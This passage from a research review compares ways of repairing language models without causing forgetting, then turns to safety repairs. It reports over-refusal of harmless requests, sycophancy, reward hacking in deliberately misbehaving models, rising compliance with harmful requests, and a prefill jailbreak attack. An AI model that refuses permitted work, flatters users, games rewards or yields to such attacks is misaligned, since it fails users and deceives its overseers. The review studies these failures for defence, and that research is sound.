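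They attributed the difference to where the student's training answers come from. In reinforcement learning, the student keeps writing new answers as its weights change, so it trains only on answers it was already fairly likely to write. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. Fine-tuning the student on correct answers it had written before training still caused severe forgetting. Having it write new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented this forgetting and took less computation than reinforcement learning.

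In a related explanation, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far the student's answers on the new task move from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, and that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original. Chen, Razin and colleagues did not always find this relationship in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looked inside a 3-billion-parameter model and found that it learned the new task faster with fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning disrupted more of the circuits behind its earlier abilities.

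Much of the contrast may come from the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated four of these comparisons, then changed only the learning rate and the batch size, the number of examples the student processes before each weight update. They cut the learning rate to between a fifth and a tenth of its original value and the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32. Each cell in the table gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tasks, in percentage points.

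| Student and new task | Fine-tuning, original settings | Fine-tuning, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, exam questions | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

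With the gentler settings, fine-tuning did no more damage than reinforcement learning to the larger student, but it still did more to the smaller one. Chen, Razin and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their student then learned the new task less well. Smaller batches may explain why the lower rate worked here, because a batch size of 16 allows eight times as many updates as a batch size of 128 over the same data.

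Gentle settings are not always enough. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which the student writes an answer and a copy of the student that can see a correct example supplies the probabilities to imitate at each word. Fine-tuning with tuned settings did about as well as self-distillation on chemistry questions and software tool use, but much worse on bar exam questions. When the student could lose no more than three points on other abilities, its bar exam score rose 18.5 points with self-distillation and 7.3 with fine-tuning. Self-distillation used about 1.3 times as many resources overall.

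Both methods could seriously damage the model's other abilities if the researchers chose settings by looking only at the new task. In chemistry, the fine-tuning run with the best score gained 2.2 points more than the run with the best overall balance but lost 7.1 points more elsewhere. Neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved separated harmful runs from harmless ones, so researchers have to test the other abilities directly. Three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, maths and harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as a full set of nine.

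### Replay and LoRA

Replay can allow faster training without the damage. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) add a second loss, computed on text like the student's original training data. That data is often secret, so they had the student generate a substitute. Given only the marker that opens a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced passages resembling web pages, scientific abstracts and computer code.

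They then trained this student to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding a KL penalty that kept the student's predictions on the replay text close to the original model's almost eliminated the drop. The penalty worked equally well whether the replay text was the student's own or came from public data used to train another model.

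Training the student to predict the public replay text word by word, with no KL penalty, caused more forgetting than no replay at all. One likely reason is that this gave the student another new kind of text to learn. Qi and Wang avoid this problem by using the unrepaired model's answers as replay targets. A3's general data also avoids it.

Replay can't help when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on so much text that it had almost no capacity left, and it could then improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. Larger models trained on less text per weight had enough capacity for both languages.

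General replay can also miss the inputs that a repair is most likely to harm. Text that the model writes freely will rarely include sentences that closely resemble the repair data, such as "It could not have been funnier". Qi and Wang's repair lowered accuracy on negation even though half of its data was replay. Replay text can protect broad abilities, but a repair probably also needs examples close to the target, chosen by a person or by a search like CoDev's.

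LoRA can reduce forgetting, but not always, and the model may learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% when training changed all the weights and 0.6% with LoRA. But final accuracy was 64.5% with full training and 59.5% with LoRA, because the model had learned less with LoRA to begin with. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, the model both learned less and forgot more with LoRA. They ran each method once, all at the same low learning rate, which may not have suited LoRA.

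Two other studies treat forgetting under LoRA as an unsolved problem. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty similar to the one in Elastic Weight Consolidation, but applies it only to the LoRA matrices. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that the matrices tend to use much less than their full capacity, and that training them to use more of it reduced forgetting. A3's Llama student, whose exam score collapsed under one set of choices, was also trained with LoRA.

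For most repairs, it seems sensible to start with a low learning rate and small batches, which take little extra computation, and then add replay with a KL penalty if performance elsewhere still drops too much. Reinforcement learning and self-distillation take more computation and make more sense when the student has to change a lot.

### Losses that accuracy doesn't show

Multiple-choice benchmarks can hide most of the damage. At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores on tests that require a written answer, such as code, maths and following instructions, fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by only 3 to 8. Even with the settings that worked best for the bar exam, fine-tuning lowered maths scores by 19 points and instruction-following scores by 23, but lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by only 0.2. The student may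 still have the knowledge but be worse at producing a usable answer.

This weakens several reassuring results. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in the Verilog student with three multiple-choice tests, and A3's checks on general ability also used multiple-choice exams. An instruction-following test did reveal losses in the agents' ten safety repairs.

A repair can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose one repaired model refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only half of the harmless ones, while another refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones. The first looks better if only harmful requests are counted. Irpan and colleagues chose among their jailbreak repairs using the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2ab / (a + b), which is 0.66 for the first model, 0.90 for the second, and zero for a model that refuses everything.

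Training the small model Gemma 2 2B on old answers from GPT-3.5 reduced its sycophancy but also lowered its MMLU accuracy, with both measured by the same kind of score. The model avoided sycophancy in 61.8% of cases, up from 48.9%, but its accuracy fell from 61.0% to 52.8%. With preference training, it avoided sycophancy in 72.0% of cases and its accuracy was 60.9%.

Changes in confidence can create extra work even if every answer stays the same. In a hypothetical company, a person checks every answer with confidence below 0.65. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. Before a repair, the person checks 70 answers and finds 20 errors. Afterwards, the student is less confident about everything, so the person checks 460 answers and finds 60 errors. Accuracy is still 90% and confident errors have fallen from 80 to 40, but the person has more than six times as much work, and only 13% of the checks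 find an error, compared with 29% before.

Lippmann and colleagues' repairs may have had this cost in addition to their half-point loss of accuracy.

### When one safety repair worsens another failure

Consistency training is one of the more promising remedies for sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether repairing one failure this way affects others. They trained Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open Google model. When a user repeatedly rejects its answers, the model starts to sound emotionally distressed. It can also fail under a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely".

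Lower numbers are better in every column. Sycophancy is relative to the unrepaired student, and frustration is on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows how much the attack raises the share of harmful requests the student obeys.

| Failure targeted by the repair | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Effect of prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
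| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The frustration repair nearly eliminated frustration but raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the student model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. The jailbreak repair did not reduce jailbreaks on this test, but it greatly reduced sycophancy and frustration. All these results come from one student model, so others may respond differently. Scores on general tests barely changed, so a check on general ability would not have detected the increase in jailbreaks.

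The outcome also depends on how the student behaved before the repair. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The two methods that use pairs of prompts with and without a cue had the largest effects. They cut reward hacking by 55 and 49 percentage points, and also reduced the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data. But sycophancy rose by 19 points with one method and by 10 with the other, and only the first increase was statistically significant.

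These students were already sycophantic without the cue, so the answers they learned to copy were often sycophantic too. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the models usually answered well when the prompt had no cue. Sycophancy also increased mainly in models without instruction training. Averaged over five other consistency methods, the increase was 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama and close to zero in the instruction-trained versions. It therefore makes sense to check that a student's own answers are good before using them as the target.

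Africa and Mani found another side effect on a separate test of harmful requests, where the models' average score for complying rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, and the paper doesn't include a comparison that would show how much of the rise consistency training caused.

CoDev rechecks every earlier concept, and the same practice would be useful for safety repairs. A developer could keep the test set from each repair and rerun all the saved sets after every new repair, along with tests for failures that nobody has repaired yet. Gautam and colleagues needed a jailbreak test to discover the side effect of the frustration repair.
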